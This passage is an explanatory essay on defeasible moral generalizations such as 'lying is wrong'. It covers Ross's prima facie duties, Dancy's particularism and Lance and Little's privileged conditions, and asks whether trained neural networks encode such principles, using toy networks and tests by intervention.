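# Defeasible moral generalizations and whether trained neural networks encode them

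## What lies between exceptionless moral rules and no moral principles at all?

A defeasible moral generalization is a claim such as "lying is wrong" that has exceptions but, according to its defenders, is still true and explains why the lies it covers are wrong. The idea comes from a debate in moral philosophy about how much of ethics can be captured in principles. It is also relevant to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples how to sort cases, because they often behave as if they were applying a default rule with exceptions.

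Suppose three people lie. Ann sells a car and tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash, though it has. When a man comes to kill the friend Ben is hiding, Ben tells him that the friend has left town. Carla is playing a card game that allows bluffing, and she announces a card she does not hold. Nearly everyone thinks that Ann did wrong and that Ben and Carla did not. Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of whether, and in what sense, "lying is wrong" is true given such cases.

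| What "lying is wrong" amounts to | Ann's lie about the car | Ben's lie to the killer | Carla's bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exceptionless rule | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lying always counts against an act, but can lose | Wrong | Permissible: saving a life counts for more | Permissible: the fun of the game counts for more |
| Lying counts against an act by default, and the default can lapse | Wrong | Permissible: saving a life counts for more | Permissible: nothing counts against it |
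| No principle | Wrong, given the facts of this sale | Permissible, given the facts at the door | Permissible, given the game |

### Four answers

Kant accepted that even Ben does wrong. Anyone who wants an exceptionless rule but rejects that verdict has to write the exceptions into the rule, and those exceptions tend to need exceptions of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" fails to condemn people who kill in self-defence using far more force than they need, and a rule amended to cover them may need amending again. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, objects instead that exceptionless rules leave no room for moral conflict. If every lie is wrong and every rescue is right, Ben's act is both right and wrong, so one of the rules must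 be false, and the conflict he feels between honesty and his friend is only a mistake about the rules. A single master principle, such as "do whatever produces the most happiness", avoids this problem because there is no other principle for it to conflict with, but it may still be false.

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the second answer its classic form in 1930. On a principle of his kind, which philosophers now call pro tanto or contributory, lying always counts against an act, but the act may still be right overall. This handles Ben's case well. Carla's case is harder, because a defender has to hold that something counts against her bluff and that the players' pleasure outweighs it. Tsu uses a Taiwanese card game called "Bluffing" to argue that a lie told in the game does not make the act even slightly wrong. The defender can insist that the lie still counts against the act, and the particularist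 can reply that this assumes the point at issue. Intuition will not settle the dispute quickly, since a very weak reason is hard to tell apart from no reason at all.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little defend the third answer, on which lying is wrong in certain privileged conditions and Carla's game falls outside them. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, compares moral generalizations to the claim that ravens are black. People still say this after seeing an albino raven, because they do not treat the albino as relevant to what they meant. "Lying is wrong" could likewise be true and informative although some lies are innocent.

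Dancy is the best-known defender of the fourth view. On this view, Ann's lie is wrong because of what she did to that buyer in that sale, and no principle is needed to make it wrong. "Lying is wrong" is then at best a reminder that lying has often mattered before and may matter again.

Generalist views hold that principles have a fundamental part in morality, and particularist views deny it. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Väyrynen distinguishes three denials of different strengths: that there are no true moral principles, that nobody has good evidence for any, and that morality does not depend on there being any. Dancy has moved towards the last and weakest, which allows that lying might follow a neat pattern and denies only that Ann's wrongdoing depends on the pattern. Exceptionless rules and Ross's duties are both generalist. Lance and Little are hard to classify, because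 Väyrynen counts them among the leading particularists though they plainly believe in principles of a kind.

### How a reason can stop counting

In this debate, a reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, and its valence is the direction in which it counts. The fact that Ann would be lying counts against what she does. In Ben's case, lying has the same valence, but the friend's life counts for more. This is called *outweighing*. If nothing counts against Carla's bluff, the fact that she is lying has lost its valence, which is called *undercutting*. (Epistemologists draw a similar distinction for beliefs, between undercutting and rebutting defeaters; see the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*.) In *reversal*, the valence switches direction. If bluffs make the game exciting, the fact that Carla would be lying may be a reason for her to go ahead.

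A defeater is a background fact that stops a feature from counting as a reason, such as the players' agreement to a game with bluffing in it. An enabler is a background fact that lets a feature count as a reason. In Ann's case, the buyer's claim to an honest answer about the car is a plausible enabler, because without it, her saying something false might not matter. McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that the two notions are variants of one another, since the absence of an enabler is itself a defeater.

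Väyrynen reports that some philosophers see no reason at all against lying to a death-squad agent who is hunting one's daughter. If they are right, the killer at the door may have no claim to the truth either, in which case Ben's lie is also an example of undercutting. We therefore cannot tell which kind of exception applies just from the verdict that a lie is permissible.

Holism about reasons is the view that a feature that counts one way in one case may count the other way, or not at all, in another. Atomism is the view that such a feature counts the same way in every case. Dancy's favourite argument for holism comes from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks it would be strange if only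 moral reasons worked differently.

Atomists have a good reply, and *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a teaching handout on Dancy's work, treats most of the argument as depending on it. They say that the holist has described only part of the reason against Ann's act. The full reason is that she lies *to someone entitled to a sincere answer*, and because that fact is missing from Carla's game, no reason has changed its valence.

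Holism does not lead directly to particularism, because a holist can accept a principle such as "A lie counts against an act unless the parties have agreed to a game of bluff". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports Dancy's reply that, if holism is true, any such tidy pattern would be a "cosmic accident". Much therefore depends on whether the list of exceptions after "unless" is finite.

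### Principles that explain and principles that guide

The two camps can also misunderstand each other about what a principle is for. A principle can serve as a *standard*, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a *guide*, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains success but is almost useless to a person choosing shares, who would do better with "have a diversified portfolio". "Lying is wrong" may be a poor standard, if Ann's lie is wrong because it abuses the buyer's trust, and still be an excellent guide for people who are tempted and in a hurry. Väyrynen points out that a rule can even guide well because it oversimplifies. Particularists can accept rules of thumb, though some think that relying on principles makes people lazy and blind to detail. A neural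 network does not make lying wrong, so a principle inside one could only be something like a guide.

The classic doubt about written moral rules is the uncodifiability thesis, from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which holds that no universal formula captures a mature moral outlook. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drew up a code for living, following it to the letter would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong to her, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. How strong the thesis is depends on what "codifying" means.

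### What a trained neural network is

If nobody can write the rules down, people must acquire moral competence in some other way. McDowell describes a pupil who sees what to do in a few cases, hears some discussion of why, and then handles new cases unaided. Neural network training looks rather similar, at least on the surface.

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes a case as a list of numbers, the *inputs*, multiplies each input by a weight, and adds up the results. In most networks, these sums go first to *hidden units*, which are intermediate values between the inputs and the *output*, the network's answer.

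A toy example shows what hidden units can do. Let L be 1 if the act is a lie and 0 if not, let S be 1 if it saves a life, and let G be 1 if it is a move in a bluffing game. An output above zero means "wrong". An additive network, with no hidden units, might compute

output = 2L − 3S − 3G

while a gated network, with one hidden unit h that cannot fall below zero, might compute

h = max(0, L − G), output = 2h − 3S

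Ann's lie scores 2 in both networks and Ben's scores −1 in both. Carla's bluff scores −1 in the additive network and 0 in the gated one, so neither network classifies it as wrong. In the additive network, Carla's lie still contributes 2, but the −3 for the game outweighs it. In the gated network, the game undercuts the lie, so the lie contributes nothing. Because the two networks give the same verdict on all eight possible combinations of inputs, their verdicts alone cannot show this difference.

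Those weights were chosen by hand, but a trained network's weights usually start as random numbers. The programmer supplies a case with the right answer attached, say Ann's lie with the label "wrong", and compares the output with the label. If the output is −1, a procedure called back-propagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many corrections, the outputs mostly match the labels, and if training has gone well, they are also right for cases the network wasn't trained on. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has vastly more weights and learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, but its weights are corrected in the same way.

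No one writes "lying is wrong unless" into the weights. (Chatbot developers do write guidelines and train on them, but that training also works through many small corrections.) Philosophers became interested in networks because they lack written rules. Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, observes that skilled pianists and chess players cannot state rules that would produce their skill, and looks to neural models for an account of how people store and apply moral knowledge. Dancy suggested that networks might show how someone could classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, used small networks that classify moral cases to raise doubts about that suggestion. Even without a written rule, training may have produced something that functions as one.

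### Three grades of "encode"

Whether a network encodes a principle depends on how strictly we define "encode". The possible definitions are easier to compare using a thermostat whose principle is "heat the room when it is colder than 19 degrees".

The weakest claim is that the behaviour fits a rule, such as that the heating is on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A timer that ran the heating from dusk to dawn could produce the same record through a week of warm days and cold nights. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein of a person who seems to be adding 2 each time but, after 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. Any stretch of behaviour is finite, so it is compatible with a later departure from the apparent pattern. McDowell argues against the idea that our confidence in one another rests on a hidden psychological mechanism, but he grants that knowledge of a *physiological*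 mechanism could support a prediction. Researchers can examine the mechanism of a neural network.

A stronger claim is that someone can read the principle, or the facts it mentions, off the internal states. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools, so its curve reveals the temperature. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered moral foundations, broad categories of moral concern such as care and fairness, from the hidden units of language models with a simple weighted sum. This work counts against the claim in the Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020) that deep networks have no internal models or representations to read. But information can be readable from a system's internal states without affecting what the system does. A thermometer glued to the thermostat's casing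 also reveals the temperature, but the heating would run just as well without it.

The strongest claim is that the internal states cause the behaviour, which can be tested by changing those states and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Bending the strip with a finger in a warm room turns the heating on, but warming or cooling the glued-on thermometer has no effect. The gated network passes this kind of test, because holding h at zero lowers its output for Ann's lie from 2 to 0 and so changes the verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong". The additive network gives the same verdicts but has no such unit to hold at zero.

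## How can a duty be overridden and still count?

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argues against two theories about conflicting duties. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, never give way to the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that we have only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross calls Moore's view "ideal utilitarianism". Unlike the older kind of utilitarianism, it counts things besides pleasure as good.

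Ross thinks neither theory fits what people believe about promises. Someone who keeps a promise is usually thinking of the past, when he gave his word, not of whether keeping it will have the best results. Yet the same person would miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident.

In one of his arguments against Moore, Ross supposes that keeping a promise to one person would give her 1,000 units of good, that breaking it would give a stranger 1,001, and that nothing else differs. On Moore's theory, you must break the promise. Ross thinks we don't believe this, and that only a much bigger gap would justify breaking your word. A utilitarian can answer that something else always differs, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking one weakens it. If those effects are worth x and y, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x and breaking it produces 1,001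 − y. Ross replies by raising the stranger's benefit to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is any positive amount, however small. Breaking the promise then produces 1,000 + x + z, so the utilitarian must still recommend breaking it to gain z.

A utilitarian could accept that result and say that common opinion about promises is mistaken. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points out that the main ideal utilitarians also claimed to represent common opinion, and this reply would weaken that claim.

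### The list of duties

Ross offers a list of seven duties, without claiming that it is complete.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise I have made, including an implicit one |
| Reparation | A wrong I have done |
| Gratitude | A service someone has done me |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve |
| Beneficence | The fact that I can make other people's lives better |
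| Self-improvement | The fact that I can make myself more virtuous or intelligent |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that I could injure others |

He soon shortens the list to five duties. Virtue, knowledge and deserved happiness are all good things, so he treats justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce as much good as possible.

The list doesn't include a duty not to lie, which Ross derives from two of the listed duties. A lie normally injures the person who hears it, and it breaks the implicit promise to say what one really thinks, which people make by entering into conversation. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, draws out a consequence that Ross did not discuss. When McNaughton plays the card game Cheat with his children, the players have cancelled the implicit promise and the lies arguably harm no one, so the fact that he is lying doesn't count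 at all against what he does. The same goes for Carla's bluff. Ross therefore doesn't need the simple principle that every lie counts against an act. Ann's lie about the car can still be wrong because it is a lie, since lying is how she breaks faith with the buyer and harms him.

Some philosophers think Ross should have listed truthfulness as a separate duty. A teacher who gives a student an honest opinion of weak work does not seem to be doing so to please the student, and a beneficial lie may still bypass someone's will in an objectionable way. If these philosophers are right, Carla's bluff is again a problem for Ross.

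### Tendencies and duty proper

Everything on the list is what Ross calls a *prima facie* duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it belongs to a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our actual duty if it did not also belong to another morally significant kind. Our actual duty, or *duty proper*, is what we ought to do given all the relevant considerations. Ross apologises for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may be an illusion. He means a real fact about the situation, which remains a fact even when our actual duty is to do something else.

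He also describes a prima facie duty as a tendency. If you break a promise in order to help someone in distress, your act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Each tendency comes from one feature of the act, while its actual rightness or wrongness depends on its whole nature. Ross compares this with gravity. Each body that attracts a planet gives it a tendency to move in a particular direction, and where the planet actually goes depends on all the forces together. The law of gravitation has no exceptions even though the planet rarely moves as any single pull would take it. (The comparison is not perfect, as Ross says, because gravity causes motion, whereas a promise does not cause an act to be right. He thinks the relation is more like the one between the properties of a geometrical figure.)

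So Ross does believe in exceptionless principles, but they are about tendencies, and exceptions arise only in verdicts. Schwind (2014), in *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?*, describes the result as a stable valence whose strength depends on context and cannot be codified.

Olsen, in *Ross and the particularism/generalism divide* (2020), holds that Ross is no more a particularist about verdicts than Kant or a utilitarian is, although philosophers often describe him as one. Ross states a general formula that the right act is the one, among those open to you, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The formula covers every case, but applying it requires judging how much each duty weighs, and Ross says that no general rules settle that. He still makes some rough comparisons. Promises, debts of gratitude and reparation generally weigh a great deal,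 and the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, which is why we don't think it right to steal from one person to give alms to another.

### A promise and an accident

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way you come across someone who has been in an accident, and you know enough first aid to keep her alive until the paramedics arrive. If you stay, you will miss your friend.

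Meeting your friend is prima facie right because you promised, and prima facie wrong because it leaves the victim without help. Helping the victim is prima facie right because it does her a great deal of good, and prima facie wrong because it breaks the promise. If you judge that her need outweighs the promise in this case, your duty proper is to help her, but the promise is still a reason to go to the café.

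Suppose the promise has a weight of 5 and the victim's need has a weight of 20, so that helping wins by 15. Ross doesn't assign weights like these. His 1,000 and 1,001 units measure how much good each act would do, and he uses them to show that the strength of a duty is something else. The invented weights make the structure easy to see, but they are misleading in several ways.

We chose 20 and 5 because we had already decided that the victim matters more, so the subtraction only records a judgement we had to make without it. The weights also apply only to this promise and this accident. If the victim had only a grazed knee and your friend were waiting for you outside a courtroom, keeping the promise might matter more, so we can't reuse 5 as the weight of a promise in other cases.

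A single scale also requires that enough of one consideration always outweighs another. Ross says that beneficence defeats a promise only when the good is very great *and* the promise is comparatively trivial. McNaughton notes that on one reading no amount of good could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise, so no finite number would represent the promise's weight. He doesn't find this reading attractive for promises, but he thinks something similar may be true of killing an innocent child.

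Finally, 20 − 5 gives the same answer as 15 − 0. In the second case nobody is waiting in a café.

### What a losing duty leaves behind

Ross says that when we rightly break a promise, we feel "compunction", which he distinguishes from shame and repentance, and we recognise a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. You would ring your friend, explain and apologise, and perhaps pay for the next coffee. The apology would be hard to explain if the accident had simply cancelled the promise.

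Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, defends principles like Ross's and gives a case of theft. You need to call an ambulance, and the only way to pay for the call is to take some change whose owner you can never trace. You should take it, but Hooker thinks the theft still counts against the act.

This suggests a test for whether a duty was outweighed or undercut. An outweighed duty should leave something owed, such as an apology or amends, but an undercut duty should not. Carla owes the other players no apology for bluffing. Presumably Ben doesn't owe the killer one either, which is some evidence that the killer had no claim to the truth. The test is not always reliable, because the thief cannot make amends to an owner he cannot find, and people often apologise for things they had no duty to avoid.

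### Certain duties and uncertain verdicts

Ross thinks we know our general duties but can only have opinions about what we should do in particular cases. He calls the principle that promises tend to bind us self-evident, meaning that a mature person who thinks about it carefully can see that it is true without proof, even if it isn't obvious at first. A child learns that two matches and two matches make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must always make four. In the same way, we first see that it is prima facie right to keep particular promises, and then that being prima facie right is part of the nature of keeping a promise. Philosophers call this step *intuitive induction*. Unlike ordinary induction, it does not treat the earlier cases as a sample that makes the same result probable in other cases.

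The verdict on a case is neither self-evident nor deducible from anything self-evident. Even if you knew every tendency your act had, you couldn't work out from any principle how they add up. Ross compares this with judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody works out its overall beauty by logic. Any act also affects many people in ways you can't foresee. He concludes that we always take a moral risk and that doing the right thing is partly good luck, though careful reflection improves the odds.

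This contrast is probably too sharp. If you have to choose between saving a drowning child and being on time for a student, you can be about as certain of what to do as you are of any principle on Ross's list. Ross is also not always certain of the list. He calls justice a separate duty, then treats it as part of beneficence, and a few pages later writes as if it were separate again.

### The "unconnected heap" objection

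H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that views like Ross's seem to make our obligations "a heap of unrelated obligations". Forty years later, John Rawls made the related complaint that without some account of how to weigh the principles against each other, rational discussion comes to an end and we have only "half a conception" of ethics.

McNaughton replies that Ross's theory has more structure than these critics noticed, because a few basic duties explain many others. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from gratitude for what the state has done for us, from an implicit promise we make by living there, and from the good that laws do. If a government is so bad that its laws do no good, the duty loses one of these grounds and is weaker. Critics can also argue about which duties are basic. They can try to show that a duty on Ross's list is really a case of another, as Ross did with self-improvement,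 or that some duty cannot be derived from the list and so belongs on it. The basic duties do not follow from one another, but neither do the axioms of Euclid's geometry, which is still considered systematic.

I think this succeeds against Joseph but is less effective against Rawls, because knowing where a duty comes from does not tell us how much it weighs. McNaughton can explain some of the pattern. If two acts would do equal good, beneficence favours neither, so even a weak promise decides between them. When beneficence and the promise favour different acts, we must again rely on judgement. Ross replies that his opponents are no better off, since an ideal utilitarian who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can also rely only on an opinion about which is the greater good.

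### Promises got by fraud and pleasure in cruelty

Holists can agree with Ross that verdicts require judgement, but they deny that his duties always count in the same direction.

Promises are the hardest case for Ross, because fidelity is one of his basic duties. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, an ideal utilitarian who criticised him in 1932, imagined a rich miser who pretends to be a pauper to get a man to promise him money. The man learns the truth before the money is due. Most people would say that he has no reason at all to pay. The same seems true of a promise made at gunpoint. Dancy adds a stranger example, asking what my next promise gives me a reason to do if I have already promised not to keep my next three promises.

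Pleasure seems to count in favour of some acts and against others. If an outing would please the children, that is a reason to go. But if a crowd enjoys watching a hanging, their enjoyment makes the hanging worse. The enjoyment does not seem to be a small reason for the hanging that is outweighed by the victim's suffering.

Dancy also asks how we could know that a feature counts the same way everywhere. Intuitive induction is supposed to take us from one promise to all promises, but that requires seeing something in one case that tells us about the others. One answer is that a feature matters in this case if it would decide the question were it the only relevant feature, and that this will be true wherever the feature occurs. Dancy replies that the same is true of any feature, because calling it the only relevant one already guarantees that it would decide the question. If we drop the word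 "relevant", we have to imagine an act that is kind and has no other features, which makes no sense. He compares this to measuring one footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with no one else on the pitch.

### Was the duty misdescribed?

A defender of Ross can say that these examples concern features that are not basic. This works well for lying in a card game, where the basic duties of fidelity and non-maleficence remain fixed and the derived duty not to lie depends on context. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, also defends a mixed view, on which some considerations vary in valence and others do not. But the miser's promise looks like a case of fidelity itself, so Ross needs another answer for it.

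In 1939 Ross said that the conversation with the miser took place under an implicit agreement to tell the truth, which the miser broke, and that the promise was therefore void. This gives the right result, but it is hard to say which untruths and silences void a promise, since a seller doesn't have to tell a buyer everything about the goods. Utilitarians can explain why fraud voids a promise by saying that honouring fraudulent promises does no good in general. Ross can't accept this explanation without giving up his view that fidelity is an independent duty, and he gives a case against it. A dying man leaves his property with someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about the arrangement. Ross thinks it would be "outrageous" to give the property to somebody else who could make better use of it, even if no one would ever be disappointed.

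Hooker rewrites the principle instead. He says that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act if the promise is morally permissible and nobody obtained it by coercion or deception. Similarly, non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an act, and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. These principles are plausible and informative, and if they are true, a particularist who denies that there are any such principles is wrong. But a holist who allows that reasons follow patterns can accept them, because under these principles promising and pleasure, taken on their own, do not always count the same way.

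Noah Lemos, as Hooker reports him, argues that even sadistic pleasure is good, because what appals us about a wicked man's enjoyment is that he is getting a benefit he doesn't deserve. Hooker answers that something can benefit a person without having any moral value. That seems right to me, and it removes most of the support for Lemos's view.

### Does the reason include its conditions?

The other reply, from the atomist, keeps the principle simple by including the conditions in the reason itself. Your full reason to meet your friend is that you promised, freely and without being deceived, to do something that is not itself wrong, and there is no such fact in the miser's case.

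Dancy objects that the enlarged reason is no longer a reason. The fact that you promised counts in favour of going, while the fact that nobody threatened you only enables the promise to count. He says that a generalist who packs in every such condition ends up with "an elaborate guarantee" that there is a reason somewhere inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the worry that reasons this large would seldom be the same in any two cases, and that people might rarely act on them. For example, you go to the café because you promised, without thinking about duress.

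The reply shows that the examples alone cannot establish holism, because an atomist can always redescribe them. But it does not explain why the description should include duress but not the colour of the promiser's coat.

### Duties that lapse

Hooker has one more argument, which shows what is missing in Ross. He suggests that reasons for action may differ from reasons for belief because a reason for action still counts after it is overridden. Someone who has taken the colour-switching drug, by contrast, has no reason left to believe that the red-looking thing is red. But the drug undercuts the appearance of red rather than outweighing it. It should be compared with a promise that has stopped binding, which also leaves no reason to act.

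Ross came close to recognising this in the case of pleasure. He calls pleasure "prima facie good", meaning that it is good as long as it is neither undeserved nor the expression of a bad disposition. A prima facie duty is different because it is present in every case, even when another duty outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross* confirms that he thought pleasures taken in cruelty were bad, rather than good but outweighed.

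Ross gives no similar account of promises. Pickard-Cambridge also imagined someone who promises to replace a violin string by tomorrow afternoon, but the violinist then falls ill and can never play again. Ross answered that we should interpret the promise with "some common sense", since both people took it for granted that it would not apply in that event. They may have, but his theory explains how a duty is overridden by appealing to a weightier duty, and here there isn't one. The theory doesn't explain in general when a promise stops counting, or why the violinist's illness has that effect when an accident on the way to the café does not.

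## What do Lance and Little mean by a defeasible moral generalization?

Mark Lance and Margaret Little developed their theory in a series of papers between 2004 and 2008. On their theory, the promise about the violin string stops binding because keeping it no longer has any point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts their theory with Richard Holton's. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes this one. This reading fits Ben's case, since his duty to save his friend supersedes his duty not to lie, but it fits Carla's less well, because no other principle seems to take over when she bluffs. Lance and Little allow for both kinds of exception.

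### Fish eggs and matches

Lance and Little's favourite example is the claim that fish eggs turn into fish. Most fish eggs don't, because something eats them or the water is polluted. Still, a child who learns that fish eggs turn into fish has learned something true about fish eggs. "Fish eggs turn into food for other animals" would be a worse thing to teach her, even if it described what happens to more of them. Similarly, matches light when struck, even though someone camping in the rain may strike half a box without lighting one.

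So these claims are not about what usually happens. McKeever and Ridge illustrate this for morality with an imaginary world adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its inhabitants are rational creatures with shells so tough that hardly anything can hurt them. They feel pain almost only when they push themselves in athletic competition, and McKeever and Ridge ask us to suppose that this kind of pain counts in favour of what they are doing. In that world, anyone who infers from "this will cause pain" that there is a reason not to do something is usually mistaken, because the pain is usually a reason to do it. Lance and Little would say that even there, pain counts against an act by default, as it does in our world.

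A defeasible generalization can be informative without being statistical, even though, as Lance and Little accept, nobody can complete the list of its exceptions. A struck match may fail to light because it is wet, its head has crumbled, or there is no oxygen, among other reasons. But a person who knows what matches are can usually tell what has gone wrong, even if she has never met that particular problem before. She couldn't do that if she knew only the empty truth that matches light when struck unless they don't.

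Philosophers of language call sentences like "tigers have stripes" generics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics too, and that generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they tolerate. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" has far more exceptions than "mosquitoes have wings", and "stealing is wrong" might likewise have far more than "pleasure is good". For Lance and Little, being true despite exceptions isn't enough. Carrying the virus is hardly part of what it is to be a mosquito, whereas they think "lying is wrong" describes something about the nature of lying.

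### Privileged conditions

Lance and Little's solution is to restrict the conditions in which the generalization has to hold. Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, gives the general form as "in privileged conditions, all Fs are G". He also quotes their 2007 version for lying, "in privileged conditions, lying is at least wrong-making". A feature is wrong-making if it counts against an act. The claim therefore leaves open whether a particular lie is wrong overall, and whether lying counts against an act outside privileged conditions.

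The privileged conditions depend on the subject. For a fish egg, they are those in which the egg shows its nature. For killing, according to McKeever and Ridge, they are those in which things are morally as they should be. If killing someone doesn't count against an act, something has already gone badly wrong, such as an attack. For lying, Lance and Little appeal to an asymmetry in how we understand different cases. They regard all of these as varieties of one idea, but McKeever and Ridge doubt that they are.

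Lance and Little take their view of laws from the philosopher of science Marc Lange. One of Lange's examples is the "area law" of biogeography, the study of where species live, which relates an island's biodiversity to its size. Biogeographers want to use the law to predict how many species Montserrat would have if it were half as large. They don't need it to hold in a world where the Moon never formed, because such a world is irrelevant to their questions. Lance and Little think the aims of moral thought similarly determine how widely we must be able to infer from "this is a lie" to "that counts against it".

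A principle needs such a range because otherwise it would be no better than a coincidence. Robinson asks us to suppose that all the coins in his pocket are pennies. This doesn't explain why any one of them is a penny, and it doesn't imply that the quarter on his desk would have been a penny if he had put it in his pocket. By contrast, Robinson has not promised to feed his neighbours' cats while they are away, but we can infer from "Promises ought to be kept" that he would have had to feed them if he had promised. For Lance and Little, a law is just a true generalization that supports an especially broad range of these inferences and whose instances each give some support to the others.

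Robinson doesn't think any generalization can serve as a moral principle. If "promises ought to be kept" explains a duty only because it describes how promises create duties, he argues, then whatever gives promises that power is the real principle. Lance and Little can answer that they want to know which generalizations we are entitled to reason with, and never meant to offer a metaphysical account. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim that the generalizations *explain* weaker than it first sounds. A particularist could agree that we are entitled to reason from "Ann lied" to "that counts against what she did", and still hold that the facts of the sale alone, without any law, made her action wrong.

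Lance and Little think that the theory of knowledge needs defeasible generalizations. *Moral Particularism and Epistemic Contextualism* (2011) argues that it doesn't, because principles of another kind would give it enough structure.

### Knowing how far a case departs

Lance and Little describe understanding a defeasible generalization as a practical skill. If nobody can list the exceptions, understanding can't consist in knowing the list. Lance and Little imagine people who live underwater in Atlantis and understand perfectly well what matches are. These people don't try to light matches at home, but when they visit the Australian outback they strike them and get a flame. They show that they grasp the concept by not wasting matches where there is no hope of lighting them.

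The skill isn't just a matter of sorting cases into two boxes, because a case can depart from privileged conditions by a little or a lot. Suppose a new player sits down at Carla's table, and nobody has told him that the game allows bluffing. Or suppose that, between hands, another player asks Carla whether his car is blocking the road, and she lies to him for fun. In both examples people are sitting around a card table, but the second is nearly as bad as Ann's lie to the buyer, and the first is somewhere in between. A morally competent person sees this without consulting a rule about card tables. (Whether someone could write that competence down as rules is a separate question.)

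Little once said that mastering moral concepts *is* mastering defeasible generalizations. Robinson reports that Little and Lance no longer call themselves particularists. They prefer "deep contextualists", and they reject only the idea that a principle can explain something only if it has no exceptions.

### Lying in Diplomacy and pain in a race

Diplomacy is a board game in which the players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. Lance and Little hold that lying does not count against a move in this game. They say that to understand why, you have to see that the players agreed to the rules against a background in which lying normally counts against an action. If nobody had any claim to honesty, the players would have nothing to give up by agreeing. But you can understand what is wrong with Ann's lie without having heard of Diplomacy or any other case in which lying is innocent.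 Lance and Little call this explanatory asymmetry, meaning that we understand the exception through the normal case, which we can understand on its own.

Pain is their other main example. Someone in the last few miles of a marathon is usually in pain, and Lance and Little think this needn't count against running. It may even count in favour, if bearing the pain is part of the achievement. But it can be part of the achievement only because people ordinarily have good reason to avoid pain. You can understand why it is bad to burn your hand, though, without knowing anything about marathons.

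McKeever and Ridge offer a third example, without endorsing the moral view behind it. Some people think that criminals deserve to suffer, and that the pain of a punishment therefore counts in its favour. This view makes sense only because pain is normally something to avoid. People who reject the view can still understand what is bad about pain.

### The difference from Ross

Take any feature F that normally counts against an act. A principle of Ross's kind is

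for every act x, if x has F, then F counts against x

while a defeasible generalization is

for every act x in privileged conditions, if x has F, then F counts against x.

The two principles come apart only when a feature lapses or reverses.

| The exceptional case | Ross's kind of principle | Defeasible generalization |
|---|---|---|
| You break a promise in order to save someone's life | Still true, because the broken promise counts against the act | Still true, for the same reason |
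| You break a promise that a miser got from you by fraud | False, unless we redescribe the duty | Still true, because the conditions are not privileged |
| You carry on running although it hurts, and the pain is part of the achievement | False, unless we redescribe the duty | Still true, because the conditions are not privileged |

Any principle of Ross's kind implies the corresponding defeasible generalization, but not the other way round, so Lance and Little claim less than Ross does in that respect. They also claim that we understand some cases of promising through others, which Ross never says.

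The weaker claim also has drawbacks. Ross can infer "you have some reason to do it" from "you promised", whatever else is true, while Lance and Little can do so only if the conditions are privileged. Their claim is harder to refute, too. One promise that gives no reason at all to keep it is enough to refute Ross, but Lance and Little can always reply that the conditions in that case weren't privileged. That reply is too easy unless we have some independent way of telling which conditions are privileged.

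### Does lying have a nature?

Tsu (2009) makes roughly this complaint in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*. ("Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal".) Tsu begins with the comparison between lies and fish eggs. A fish egg has a genetic make-up that enables it to become a fish, and a biologist can reveal this by moving the egg to a laboratory, away from predators and pollution. But a lie always involves a liar, a motive, a listener, and consequences, and any of these can change its moral status. We have no moral laboratory in which to remove them all and look at the lie by itself.

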